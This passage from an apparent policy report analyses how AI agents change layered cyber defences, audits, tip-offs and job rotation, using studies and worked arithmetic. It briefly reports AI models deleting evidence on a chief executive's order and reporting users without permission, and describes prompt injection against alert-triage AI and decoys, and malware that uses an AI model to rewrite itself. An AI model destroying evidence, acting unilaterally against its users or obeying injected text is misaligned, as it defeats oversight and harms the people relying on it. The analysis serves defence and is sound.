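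By this formula, doubling any one of the defensive factors cuts the risk to about one in 100 million, while doubling the number of attackers less than doubles it. But these figures are much too optimistic, because the formula assumes that every attacker needs exactly the average number of tries. Some will be lucky and need far fewer, and those are the most likely to go unnoticed.

On any try, the attacker has a 5% chance of breaking the layer and a 4.75% chance (95% × 5%) of failing and getting noticed. Otherwise the attacker tries again. The correct chance of getting past the layer unnoticed is therefore 5/(5 + 4.75), or 51%, whereas Lohn's formula gives 38%. With the correct figure, four or five of the 100,000 attackers should get through all 15 layers, a hundred times as many as with that formula.

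| Change to the example | Risk of a breach by Lohn's formula | Risk when luck varies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 98.8% |
| 30 defences instead of 15 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 40 tries per defence instead of 20 | 1 in 110 million | 0.9% |
| 10% chance of noticing instead of 5% | 1 in 110 million | 1.2% |
| 200,000 attackers instead of 100,000 | 8.6% | Over 99.9% |

Lohn's general point holds after the correction, since each extra layer still nearly halves the number of attackers who get through. Reducing the risk to about 4% takes 22 layers rather than 15.

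In December 2025, between the two versions of the paper, Lohn published a much gloomier op-ed. It warned of "the breakdown of core defenses like defense in depth" against adaptive, large-scale attackers, according to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). The paper's May 2026 revision still concludes that layered defences have some chance of holding.

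The two positions are compatible. A firm with eight of these layers faces a risk of about 5% from ten attackers, which it might reasonably accept. Against 100,000 attackers, the same firm is certain to be breached, with nearly 500 of them getting in. Fourteen more layers would bring the risk back to about 5%. Layers that were adequate against a few human attackers can therefore fail against many more, even though adding layers still works. Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that security experts hold a similar view and think familiar cybersecurity and policy choices can largely control the risk. But firms may not have enough layers, and the layers may be less independent than the model assumes.

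### What one administrator account does

The model multiplies together the chances of breaking each layer, which is correct only if breaking one layer doesn't help with the next. Suppose one administrator account at the firm with 22 layers can switch off 15 of them, and stealing that account takes as many tries as breaking an ordinary layer. An attacker then has to beat only the account and the other seven layers, so the firm is back to eight layers and nearly 500 of the 100,000 attackers get in. If the account can switch off all 22, about 51,000 get in.

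Buying more defences doesn't help if the same account controls them. The firm would do better to split the account's powers, or to protect the account with a hardware key that the help desk can't replace over the phone.

Lohn also assumes that defenders repair everything after each discovery, for instance by resetting passwords and fixing software. Nearly all of the 100,000 attackers get caught, so the firm would face about 274 discoveries a day if they were spread over a year. The real number of repairs could be much smaller, because one repair may also shut out other attackers, an effect the model doesn't include.

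But repairs are disruptive. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), every action open to the defending agents made the system less available to its users, so the agent that did nothing was best if only availability mattered. Against one simulated attacker, no active agent would have been worth using unless the harm from attacks had counted about 30% more heavily, but against another, an active agent would have been worth using even if the harm had counted 30% less. A firm that can't tell which attacker it faces may sometimes decide not to respond.

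Leaving broken layers unrepaired is dangerous against an attacker who learns. If defenders repair them, each campaign against the 22 layers has a one in 2.4 million chance of success. If they don't, an attacker who reuses earlier breaches gets in after about 418 failed tries in total, having been caught about 21 times.

Lohn also assumes that attackers won't tell each other which layers they have broken, because defenders might be listening. That seems right for rival criminals, but not for one criminal with 100,000 agents, who can have them all share what they learn. The agents could make the 418 failed tries at the same time, before anyone has responded to the first alarm.

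### Are agents harder to notice?

The result depends heavily on the detection rate. If the chance of noticing a failed try falls from 5% to 4%, the 22-layer firm's risk of a breach rises from 4% to 33%. At a 2.5% chance of detection, a breach is practically certain. We can't tell from the AI Security Institute's ranges which figure is realistic, because nobody was watching them.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect agents to be harder to detect than earlier attackers. Much security software checks for known signs of an attack, such as a piece of malicious code or a hacking group's habits, but agents can keep changing both. In 2025 Google found malware called PROMPTFLUX that was designed to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its entire source code every hour. Agents can also hide among the authorised agents that a firm uses to run its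 systems.

Attackers can also divide the work between models from different companies, so that no provider sees the whole attack. In one experiment, two models working together produced malicious code 43% of the time, compared with 3% when the researchers used them separately. If agents make sophisticated attacks common, security teams can no longer focus on a few serious cases.

These are mostly reasons to expect a problem, and the researchers say that hardly anyone has studied how to detect agents. Alert overload is better documented. A study they cite found that security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and never look at 67% of them. If the 22-layer firm ignored the same share at random, its 5% chance of noticing a failed attempt would fall to 1.65%, and about 250 of the 100,000 attackers would get in.

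AI can help defenders review alerts. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a test in which analysts with AI assistance finished investigations more accurately and 45% to 61% faster. In another exercise, an AI agent halved the number of alerts that people had to review. With both improvements, a team that now reads about 1,480 of its 4,484 alerts would have 2,242 to review and could read about 2,150 of them. These results come from controlled tests, though, and an attacker might use prompt injection to make the AI dismiss a real alert.

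In the same exercise, the average time to respond to an incident fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through the Zero Energy network took a little over five hours, so the shorter response time might let defenders act before such an attack finishes. That depends on a person or an automated system raising the alarm early.

### Decoys

Defenders can also improve their chance of noticing an attacker by setting up decoys, known as *honeypots*. These are fake servers, files or passwords that look valuable but have no legitimate use. Anyone who accesses one is probably acting maliciously, so decoys produce almost no false alarms. They also don't depend on recognising an attacker's methods, so they are well suited to detecting agents that keep changing theirs.

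Skilled people fall for decoys. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which 120 professional testers explored a network containing decoys. All 120 interacted with the decoys, including those who had been warned about them. If decoys doubled the chance of noticing each failed attempt from 5% to 10%, the risk to the 22-layer firm would drop to about one in 150,000.

Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, built a decoy that can tell AI agents from people. It uses prompt injection against attackers, giving them hidden instructions that a language model may obey but a person or a simple program would not. It also measures how quickly they reply. By early 2026 the decoy had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts and identified 14 possible AI agents, three of which it confirmed by both methods. Fully autonomous attackers were apparently still rare then, but the decoy mostly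 attracted random scanning of low-value targets and would have missed agents working under close human direction.

An attacker can slow an agent down to make it look human, but this sacrifices some of the speed that makes agents dangerous. The attacker can also tell the agent to check for decoys. Convincing decoys are harder to detect but cost more, and prices range from a few thousand dollars to millions. A badly isolated decoy may also give an intruder a route into the real network.

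Decoys work against insiders too. A firm that puts a fake file outside the area where its AI agent is supposed to work will find out if the agent strays, whether because of an attacker, an employee or the agent's own error.

### What more money buys each side

If attackers and defenders both use agents, it matters which side gains more by spending more. In July 2026 Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, compared the two. For attack, they used 39 hacking challenges. For defence, they used 31 questions about two past intrusions in a simulated company, which agents had to answer by searching security records. The table shows how three models scored when each attempt could cost up to 80 cents, and then up to $2.10:

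| Model | Attack, 80 cents | Attack, $2.10 | Defence, 80 cents | Defence, $2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that a larger budget reliably improves attack but not defence. An attacking agent uses the extra money to recover from false starts, while a defending agent often spends it on more searches after it has missed the important clue. Raising DeepSeek's spending limit again, to $4.20, brought its defence score only to 73.9%.

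There is little evidence for a general rule. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on attack, and Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on defence. The defence questions are also old and public. Opus 4.8 got half the points without seeing any of the records, presumably because the answers were in its training data, and spending more money can't improve a memorised answer.

Attack and defence were both cheap. GPT-5.5 cost $1.16 per solved attack challenge, and Opus 4.8 cost about 31 cents per attempt at a defence question, excluding the security records system and analysts' time to check the answers. The models' safeguards favoured defenders somewhat. Claude Fable 5 refused every attack challenge, while refusals affected only five of its 93 attempts at defence questions. But an attacker could use DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refused nothing.

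### Proofs and patches

AI has also made it cheaper to remove flaws altogether. *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as that no input can make it crash in a particular way. It used to take years of expert work, and verifying the core of one small operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (ready-made code that other programs share). In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that almost no one could afford such work before.

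Like a passkey, a proof eliminates one kind of failure, so it is worth more than another imperfect layer. Lohn points out that if one defence always fails and another never does, their average failure rate is 50%, but together they stop every attack.

The guarantee is narrow, however. One of the Anthropic proofs covers memory errors in single-threaded test programs built from a library, on inputs up to a set size. Tolmach and Klaus explain in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a proof shows only that a model of the program meets a written specification. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and describing the program accurately. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells this service, but Keles agrees in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that formally verified systems can still have bugs. A proof about a library also can't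 stop a firm's help desk from giving an intruder a new password.

Other flaws still need a *patch*, an update that fixes the code. AI has made these flaws much easier to find. Steffenson reports in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser. War on the Rocks reports that Anthropic estimated other developers, including makers of open models, would match Mythos within six to 18 months. Defenders who get such a model first can fix many flaws before criminals find them.

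But by CSIS's count, attackers start using a published flaw after about a day and a half, so a firm that installs updates after two weeks is exposed for about twelve and a half days each time. About 30 flaws a year, evenly spaced, would leave it exposed all the time. In the 22-layer example, each layer that a missing patch leaves open roughly doubles the risk of a breach, and five open layers raise it from 4% to 69%.

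AI can write a patch in minutes, but installing it can still be slow. A hospital or power station may have to test the update on old equipment and wait until it can safely switch the equipment off. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that military networks can no longer count on fixing weaknesses before an enemy uses them, and should prepare to keep operating with intruders inside. For a firm in the same position, that means keeping backups intruders can't reach and making sure no single account gives access to everything.

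## Do audits and tip-offs still catch misconduct?

A dishonest employee is already past most of the defenses that keep intruders out, so employers rely on audits and tip-offs. An audit can deter people who expect it, detect theft, and preserve records that help convict the thief. AI agents mainly threaten detection, because they can forge the documents that auditors read. They could also weaken deterrence if employees come to believe that auditors can no longer spot forgeries.

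### How likely must punishment be?

In the illustrative fraud, a 40% chance of a $150,000 penalty was enough to deter an organiser who had to give an accomplice half of the $100,000. If an AI agent does the accomplice's work, the organiser keeps the full $100,000, so the chance has to exceed two thirds ($100,000 ÷ $150,000) to deter them.

That is a demanding standard, because the auditors have to look in the right place and recognise the fraud, and the employer has to punish it. If each of these three steps happens 80% of the time, the overall chance is only 51%. For the overall chance to reach two thirds, each step would have to happen about 87% of the time.

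Recovering the stolen money also helps deter fraud. If a fraudster who is caught must also repay the $100,000, they lose $250,000 in total, and the chance of detection needed to deter them falls to 40%. But few victims in ACFE's study recovered everything.

### Evidence that audits deter

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money (Olken 2007, *Monitoring Corruption*). Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, Olken told 283 randomly chosen villages that auditors would definitely come. When the roads were finished, engineers dug core samples to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what each village said it had spent. Olken also built four short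 test roads to measure how much material disappears without any theft.

In villages with the usual 4% risk of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing. In villages where an audit was certain, 19.2% was missing, about 30% less. The result for roads alone narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but the result that includes culverts and retaining walls meets it.

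The threat of an audit seems to have caused the fall. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages that auditors also visited during construction did no better than the rest.

Even so, almost a fifth of the money was missing in villages that knew auditors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but most were procedural faults, such as missing receipts, that would not convict anyone. The most likely punishment was embarrassment, since the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Audits had the most effect where the village head faced an election within two years. Officials also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't check. The programme was still worth its cost. Each audit cost $500 and improved the road by $1,165 on average. J-PAL's *Controlling Corruption* puts the net gain to the village at $245.

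Brazil has chosen towns for audit by public lottery since 2003. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compares towns that had been audited before with towns facing their first audit. Auditors found 8% less corruption in the previously audited towns. Both groups had the same chance of being drawn, so the 8% measures the added effect of having been audited and excludes any effect of the lottery itself.

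A past audit also made later legal action 20% more likely, and the researchers estimate from their model that fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption. Mayors also seem to have learned from audits of neighbouring towns, since corruption in towns with local media fell by 7.5% for each additional neighbour audited.

Avis and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the Brazilian government told 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and cut the share of purchasing that involved waste or corruption by about 20%. In Indonesia, raising the risk of an audit by 96 points cut missing spending by 30%. The studies used different measures, but their results suggest that an employer may get much of the benefit of audits without auditing everything.

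A third experiment looks at what potential wrongdoers believe. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, had 2,506 people in nine countries play a bribery game for about $15 each. An investor could offer a public servant a bribe, which hurt a third player if accepted. In some games a monitor could give up 5 points to report the investor, who then had a 50% chance of losing 20 points. A selfish monitor would never report, but adding a monitor still made investors about 10 percentage points less likely to offer a bribe.

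The effect came from investors who expected the monitor to report. They were about 20 percentage points less likely to offer a bribe, and once the researchers accounted for that expectation, the monitor's presence made no difference. Investors thought German monitors were the most likely to report, but the Germans reported no more often than the Americans or the Chinese. The researchers didn't assign beliefs at random, so the investors who expected a report may have been more honest anyway. If the finding holds, an employer has to convince staff that audits work, and news that AI can fool auditors could increase fraud even where that news is wrong.

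### Small frauds in large numbers

AppZen, which sells software that checks expense claims, found no AI-generated receipts among the fakes it flagged in March 2025. The share rose to about 14% that September (ICAEW, *Expenses fraud how to spot an AI-generated receipt*, 2025) and 70.8% by mid-May 2026 (PYMNTS, *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*, 2026). The latest figure is based on 1,471 receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies. On average, each employee submitted about two receipts and claimed about $200, for a total of $148,143.

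These figures don't show that fraud has grown. *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) notes that cheats used to rely on templates from specialised websites. Many of them may have switched to AI. AppZen's technology chief told Treasury News Network that fakes are still a tiny percentage of all receipts (*Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*).

A survey for Emburse, another expense software company, found that 40% of American employees had used AI to make a fake receipt. If that were right, AppZen would probably have caught far more than 745 people, unless it misses nearly everyone who does this.

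AI-generated fakes average about $100 each, compared with $182 for fakes made from templates. AppZen thinks cheats deliberately keep the amounts below the limit for automatic approval. Someone who risks a $150,000 penalty to gain $100 loses on average if the chance of the penalty is above one in 1,500, so even a poor audit should deter these claims if the employer punishes the people it catches. If the employer only rejects the claim, the cheat risks nothing by trying again.

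Most companies that audit expenses by hand examine only about 10% of spending, according to AppZen research reported in an older article by PYMNTS. The table shows how likely a company is to catch someone at least once under three assumptions about its checks:

| Fakes submitted by one person | Checks 10% of claims, recognises every fake | Checks 10% of claims, recognises one fake in ten | Checks all claims, recognises nine fakes in ten |
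|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| 2 | 19% | 2% | 99% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% | Over 99.9% |

Someone who splits a large theft into many small ones gives a random sample more chances to catch them. Small frauds are harder for auditors to catch when hundreds of employees submit one or two each, or when nobody looks at small claims at all. Automated review addresses both problems, because software can check a $20 taxi receipt as easily as a $20,000 invoice. SAP Concur, an expense management company, runs more than 80 million automated checks a month. But checking every claim achieves little if the software can't tell fake receipts from genuine ones.

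### When forgery takes no work

Auditors have trusted documents partly because a convincing forgery took skill or money. A free image generator can now produce a realistic receipt in under a minute.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested whether people can still spot fakes by eye. In the study, 136 people looked at real and AI-generated photographs of the kind found in small legal disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods, deliveries and receipts. They were right 64.8% of the time overall, but no better than chance on images from the two best generators. Four AI models never mistook a real photograph for a fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from one of those generators. These four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, though image generators are improving too.

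Experienced reviewers did little better with loan documents. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms from one consenting person. AI agents replaced the name, address and account numbers to create three fictitious loan applicants, but left the layout and amounts unchanged. Three people who had worked in lending each reviewed one applicant's files without knowing they had been altered. Only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%) included a concern that pointed to a real alteration.

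All 14 involved numbers that didn't match, such as two versions of an account number in one statement. The reviewers caught 39% of the files that contradicted themselves, 6% of those that contradicted only another file, and none of the 31 with no contradiction. Some reviewers also said that parts of a statement looked edited, but the genuine statements looked the same.

Three reviewers are too few to show how the profession would do, and the study comes from a company that sells fraud detection. The reviewers also saw no genuine files, so we don't know how often they would have raised false alarms. Software could compare every number in an application and catch all the contradictions, but a forger could use the same software to remove them first.

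There is less evidence about invoices. The finance company Ramp says its software flagged more than $1 million of fraudulent invoices in 90 days, but the reports don't give the share that involved AI. *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of 750 American finance staff, 70% of whom said either that someone had attempted payment fraud against their organisation within two years or that they couldn't be sure nobody had. The 70% figure is weak evidence because it includes people who saw nothing.

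### Asking someone who has no reason to lie

An auditor who doubts a document can check with its supposed issuer. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) advises organisations to confirm the source and the underlying record through an authenticated channel, and to ignore logos, seals and reference numbers in the image. For expenses, PYMNTS recommends matching each receipt to the card payment. If an employee spends $40 on dinner and submits a convincing fake receipt for $90, the card record still shows $40.

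Checking expense claims against the bank's card records still works when forging a receipt takes no effort, because the bank keeps the records. To change them, an employee would have to break into the bank or recruit someone who works there, and an AI agent that makes better receipts doesn't help with either. Software can also run this check on every claim paid with a company card.

The third party has to be independent, though. Olken describes suppliers who could inflate the quantities on official receipts and share the money with village officials. Such a supplier would also confirm the false receipt to an auditor. In Brazil, fraudsters commonly use firms that exist only on paper, and an AI agent could now answer the auditor's emails for such a firm. The auditor therefore shouldn't use the contact details on the invoice, and may do better to ask a bank or the tax office.

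A card record also can't show what a purchase was for. In the Emburse survey, more than a quarter of American employees admitted claiming personal purchases as business expenses, and those payments really happened.

Auditors sometimes have to inspect the work in person. In Indonesia, villages reported prices accurately, and nearly all the missing money was hidden by overstating quantities. Anyone could find out the price of gravel, but measuring how much was in the road required digging. Brazil sends 10 to 15 auditors to a town for one or two weeks to inspect building work as well as accounts. AI does little to make such visits cheaper, but it doesn't make the auditors easier to fool either. An Indonesian audit cost $500, less than 6% of the $8,875 average project budget.

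### Recording who gave the order

If a company's AI agent pays a false invoice, a list of payments shows only that the agent sent the money. A manager may have ordered the payment, an outsider's message may have fooled the agent, or the agent may have made a mistake. To tell these apart, a log has to record:

- who gave the agent the task, confirmed by a login that others can't easily borrow
- the exact wording of the request, and of the agent's standing instructions
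- everything the agent read before it acted, including emails and web pages
- each action, with its time, its result and the name of anyone who approved it
- if another agent passed on the task, the whole chain back to a person.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an event record that includes the actor, the action, the time, the context and any supporting evidence, but has no separate entry for the person who gave the instruction.

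The log also has to survive the person it incriminates, who may run the company. Most of the models in Rivasseau's test deleted evidence when a chief executive told them to. A *tamper-evident* log is one that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. A common way to build one is to give each entry a fingerprint computed from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

fᵢ = H(entryᵢ, fᵢ₋₁)

H is a hash function, a calculation whose result, or fingerprint, changes unpredictably if anything in the input changes. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the company should regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider, such as its external auditor. This shows that entries are missing but doesn't prevent their deletion.

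When a manager gives an AI agent a vague order to increase profits, a log can show whether the agent reported how it was meeting the target and whether the manager opened the report. That would help a prosecutor who has to prove wilful ignorance, although the log can't prove what the manager intended by the order.

### If fewer people know

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in ACFE's study, more than any kind of audit. They depend on somebody noticing the fraud and deciding to report it. If five colleagues know enough to suspect a fraud, and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 67%. If a report always leads to punishment, that is just enough to deter the $100,000 fraud without any audit. If AI agents that don't report fraud replace four of the five colleagues, the chance falls to 20%. Customers and suppliers may still notice something, but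 they don't see the company's internal records.

Olken also tested ways to get villagers to speak up. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and attendance rose by about 40%. Others received both the invitations and anonymous comment forms. Neither measure reduced missing spending much on average. The invitations did reduce the amount missing from wages, probably because workers had a personal interest in checking what officials claimed to have paid them. Few people had the same interest in checking how much rock was used. The comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools handed them out, bypassing the village government.

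A tip line is most useful when the people who might report misconduct have lost something themselves and the suspects don't control the line. Staff who might notice fraud against their employer often lose nothing, because the loss falls on the owners.

### Should AI agents report wrongdoing?

An agent that takes over the work of a fraudster's colleague sees what the colleague would have seen, but it has no job to lose and no friendship with the fraudster. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that agents should sometimes have a duty to report severe wrongdoing by the organisations that make or deploy them. Some models already try to report wrongdoing, as GPT-5.2 did in Rivasseau's test. In 2025 Kushal Agrawal and colleagues built WhistleBench, a test of how readily models pass on information without their user's permission.

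False reports are a serious objection to having agents report misconduct, because agents handle so many honest tasks. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a year, and 100 of those tasks are part of a fraud. If the agents report 90% of the fraudulent tasks and wrongly report one honest task in 1,000, they will send 90 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones. A compliance officer could sort through these in private, but an agent that emailed the police or a newspaper each time would do a lot of damage to innocent people.

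Outsiders could also plant a message that persuades the agent to accuse a rival or attach confidential files to a report. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use a reporting channel to extract secrets. If the agent can report only to a fixed address inside the company, attackers can't use the channel to send files out, but false accusations would still get through.

Confidentiality is harder to resolve, especially at home. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a smart house that detects marijuana in a teenager's room and could call the police. They favour very strong privacy at home, and their proposal covers only reports about organisations. At work, employees who expect an agent to report them may stop asking it whether something is legal, so the company would lose a chance to prevent some offences.

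They propose to address most of these problems with an escalation path that starts with the company's compliance department and goes up to an independent auditor and then a regulator. A report counts as protected whistleblowing if the agent had legitimate access to the information, makes a specific allegation that reliable evidence doesn't contradict, and uses an authorised channel. The system then replaces the agent's identity with a pseudonym, and only designated investigators can look up the real one.

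The evidence rule could protect a careful fraudster, because forged records would contradict a true report. Reporting to the compliance department first also fails if the suspects control it, much as village governments could influence who received Olken's comment forms. Under the formal rules, an agent may go straight to the auditor or regulator only in urgent cases. The paper also allows a case to move up if the compliance department doesn't act, but somebody outside the department would have to notice.

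Liability for a false report is also unclear. An EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, but Slavkovik and colleagues question whether it covers someone who sets up an AI system to do the reporting. Companies have little incentive to install such a system without legal pressure, since it costs money and may expose them. An insider who runs an open model on a private computer can leave the reporting channel out.

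## Do job rotation and separation of duties still work?

When an AI agent takes over a colleague's work, one fewer person could notice a fraud. *Job rotation*, which moves staff between posts, and *mandatory leave*, which requires them to take time off, both make someone else do an employee's work and see how it was done. Separation of duties requires a second person for each sensitive task.

Job rotation and leave can stop misconduct by breaking up the repeated dealings that bribery relies on, and by giving a newcomer the chance to notice any scheme that needs constant upkeep. An AI agent could do the upkeep while an employee is away, but it is much less useful for getting two strangers to trust each other enough to exchange a bribe.

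### Why bribery needs a relationship

An official can take a bribe and then decide honestly anyway. Tirole argued that no court will enforce a bribe, so bribery is easier to sustain between people who expect to meet again.

In *Staff Rotation*, Abbink (1999) tested this at the University of Bonn after the German government had ordered regular rotation in sensitive posts. Each round paired a "firm" with an "official", though the instructions avoided those words. The firm could pay two talers, a play currency, to offer the official up to nine more. An official who accepted received three times the amount offered. The official then made either an honest decision or a manipulated one, which favoured the firm and cost each of the 16 other participants three talers. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would be disqualified and lose all their earnings.

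With a bribe of six talers, the payoffs were:

| What happens in the round | Firm gets | Official gets |
|---|---|---|
| No bribe, honest decision | 36 | 36 |
| Bribe, manipulated decision | 48 | 48 |
| Bribe, honest decision | 28 | 54 |

The official earns six talers more by taking the bribe and deciding honestly than by returning the favor. But a firm that meets the same official again can stop paying, and the official then loses the 12 talers a round from the arrangement. If the official meets a different firm each time, he or she loses nothing by cheating the briber.

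Abbink compared pairs who stayed together for 30 rounds with players who got a random partner every round:

| | Fixed pairs | Re-matched pairs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 | −44% |
| Rounds with a manipulated decision | 43.3% | 14.3% | −67% |
| Average earnings per player per round | 29.59 | 32.22 | +9% |

Officials rejected bribes about as often in both groups. Officials manipulated fewer decisions because firms offered less and because those who took a bribe were less likely to return the favour. Some still did favours for strangers who bribed them, so bribery can work without a relationship, though having one helps.

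The experiment was simpler than a real office in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Players couldn't recognise each other, whereas a real briber can ask around about a new official. But officials in the game couldn't report a bribe, so approaching a stranger was less risky than in a real office.

Later experiments found that rotation reduces corrupt decisions, but their results differ on whether it reduces bribe offers. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers. German firms responded by offering fewer and smaller bribes, but the effect on Chinese firms was not significant. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020), a Czech study, found that rotation didn't change the share of firms offering bribes, although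 officials accepted fewer of them. People may therefore keep offering bribes to staff even when an employer rotates them.

### Evidence from customs offices and banks

Many customs services rotate their officers. *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* (Bergin, 2023) reviewed the research and found that almost all the support for rotation came from economic models and laboratory experiments. The field evidence is thin. Moldova moved 168 customs staff in the second half of 2002, and the customs service itself reported that its Cahul office, where 80% of the staff changed, collected more revenue in one week than in the previous month. In a Kenyan survey of 107 people, 70% agreed that rotation had improved revenue collection, but this is only their opinion.

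Bergin also describes several cases where rotation failed. It didn't stop bribery in a Shenzhen customs division that had copied its practices from other divisions. In Serbia in the 1990s, corrupt networks quickly adapted to new border crossings. A Mexican customs official sold the secret rotation schedule to organised criminals. Officers in Benin paid bribes to get lucrative posts, then took more bribes partly to recover the money.

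Brokers can also undo the effect of rotation. In one economic model that Bergin cites, a broker who stays in place gets to know each new official and sells the connection to many clients. An AI agent might make it cheaper for a broker to research each new official, though nobody seems to have studied this. The broker would still have to take the risk of approaching the official first.

Bank lending provides better evidence. A loan officer who hides a borrower's troubles looks good until someone else takes over the file. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, found that officers who expected to rotate wrote more accurate reports that contained more bad news. Admitting bad news hurts an officer's career less than having a successor expose it.

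Job rotation works only if the successor can check what the previous officer did. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied crop loans at an Indian bank that moved its loan officers about every three years. The farmers had no financial reports, so officers relied mostly on their own judgement of whether a borrower was honest. Each loan lasted exactly a year, so an officer about to leave knew a successor would have to collect it. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones. The figure was 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month.

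The researchers think departing officers chose borrowers less carefully because the bank couldn't tell whose fault a default was. The officers behaved better when there was a record to check. Near the end of their terms, they were less likely to lend to people who had already defaulted on a loan from the bank.

If officers can use AI to forge a borrower's paperwork, a successor may find nothing wrong with the file, and rotation would deter less misconduct. This is an inference, but Ren and colleagues found that experienced reviewers missed most AI-made alterations to bank statements. Successors, like auditors, may have to check records with whoever issued them.

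Rotation also costs money and reduces expertise. Bergin lists relocation, training, lower morale and the loss of local knowledge among the drawbacks. In El Salvador, Bergin writes, poor planning left some rotated customs staff without the access they needed. Abbink adds that officials who must learn several jobs need more education and may expect higher pay. Rotation breaks up honest working relationships as well as corrupt ones.

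### Two weeks away from the desk

Mandatory leave can expose fraud because many frauds need upkeep. A clerk who has stolen a customer's payment may have to adjust the accounts every few days to hide the gap. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (2025) says that most internal frauds need the offender's constant presence. The Federal Reserve expects American banks to keep staff in sensitive positions, such as those who handle wire transfers, away for at least two consecutive weeks.

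Time away from the office works as a safeguard only if another employee processes the absent person's daily work, the bank cuts off that person's remote access, and colleagues don't carry out that person's instructions.

If a scheme needs attention on one day in every 30, two weeks of leave on random dates has about a 47% chance of including that day. An employee who chooses the dates can avoid it. Employers who want to catch such schemes should therefore choose some of the dates themselves or make the absence longer.

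No study seems to have tested what happens when the absent employee has an AI agent, but the likely effect is easy to work out. In the illustrative fraud, an organiser who acts alone faces a 25% chance of a $150,000 penalty and comes out $62,500 ahead on average. Suppose that mandatory leave adds a separate 60% chance of exposure. The chance of the penalty then rises to 70%:

1 − (0.75 × 0.40) = 0.70

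The expected penalty is now $105,000, so the fraud loses $5,000 on average. If the organiser's agent keeps adjusting the records during the leave, the stand-in sees nothing odd and the fraud is worth $62,500 again.

The Federal Reserve's guidance doesn't mention AI agents, but an agent left running while an employee is away would defeat both of the guidance's rules about access, because it has electronic access to the bank's systems and carries out the absent employee's instructions. The agent's access therefore has to stop when the employee's does. That includes access through its API keys, its scheduled tasks and any other agents to which it has passed work.

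The stand-in also shouldn't use the absent employee's agent, because its saved instructions could make it leave the suspicious entries out of every summary. A new agent that works from the original records would be safer. It may also be cheaper than having a person cover the job, since it needs no relocation and little training.

### Moving the person but not the agent

Rotation should still break up trust between people, even when they use AI agents. A customs officer's agent can write a friendly message proposing a corrupt deal to a trader at the new post, but the trader may still report it. However, an officer who keeps the same agent also keeps its instructions, contacts and methods for hiding payments, so the scheme can start again as soon as the agent has access to the new office's records.

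If staff rotate and the agent stays instead, each new manager inherits an agent with instructions that somebody else wrote. An outsider who has learned how to manipulate that agent also doesn't have to start again when the staff change. These are inferences too, but they suggest giving staff a new agent when they change jobs and having their successors read the old agent's instructions before using it.

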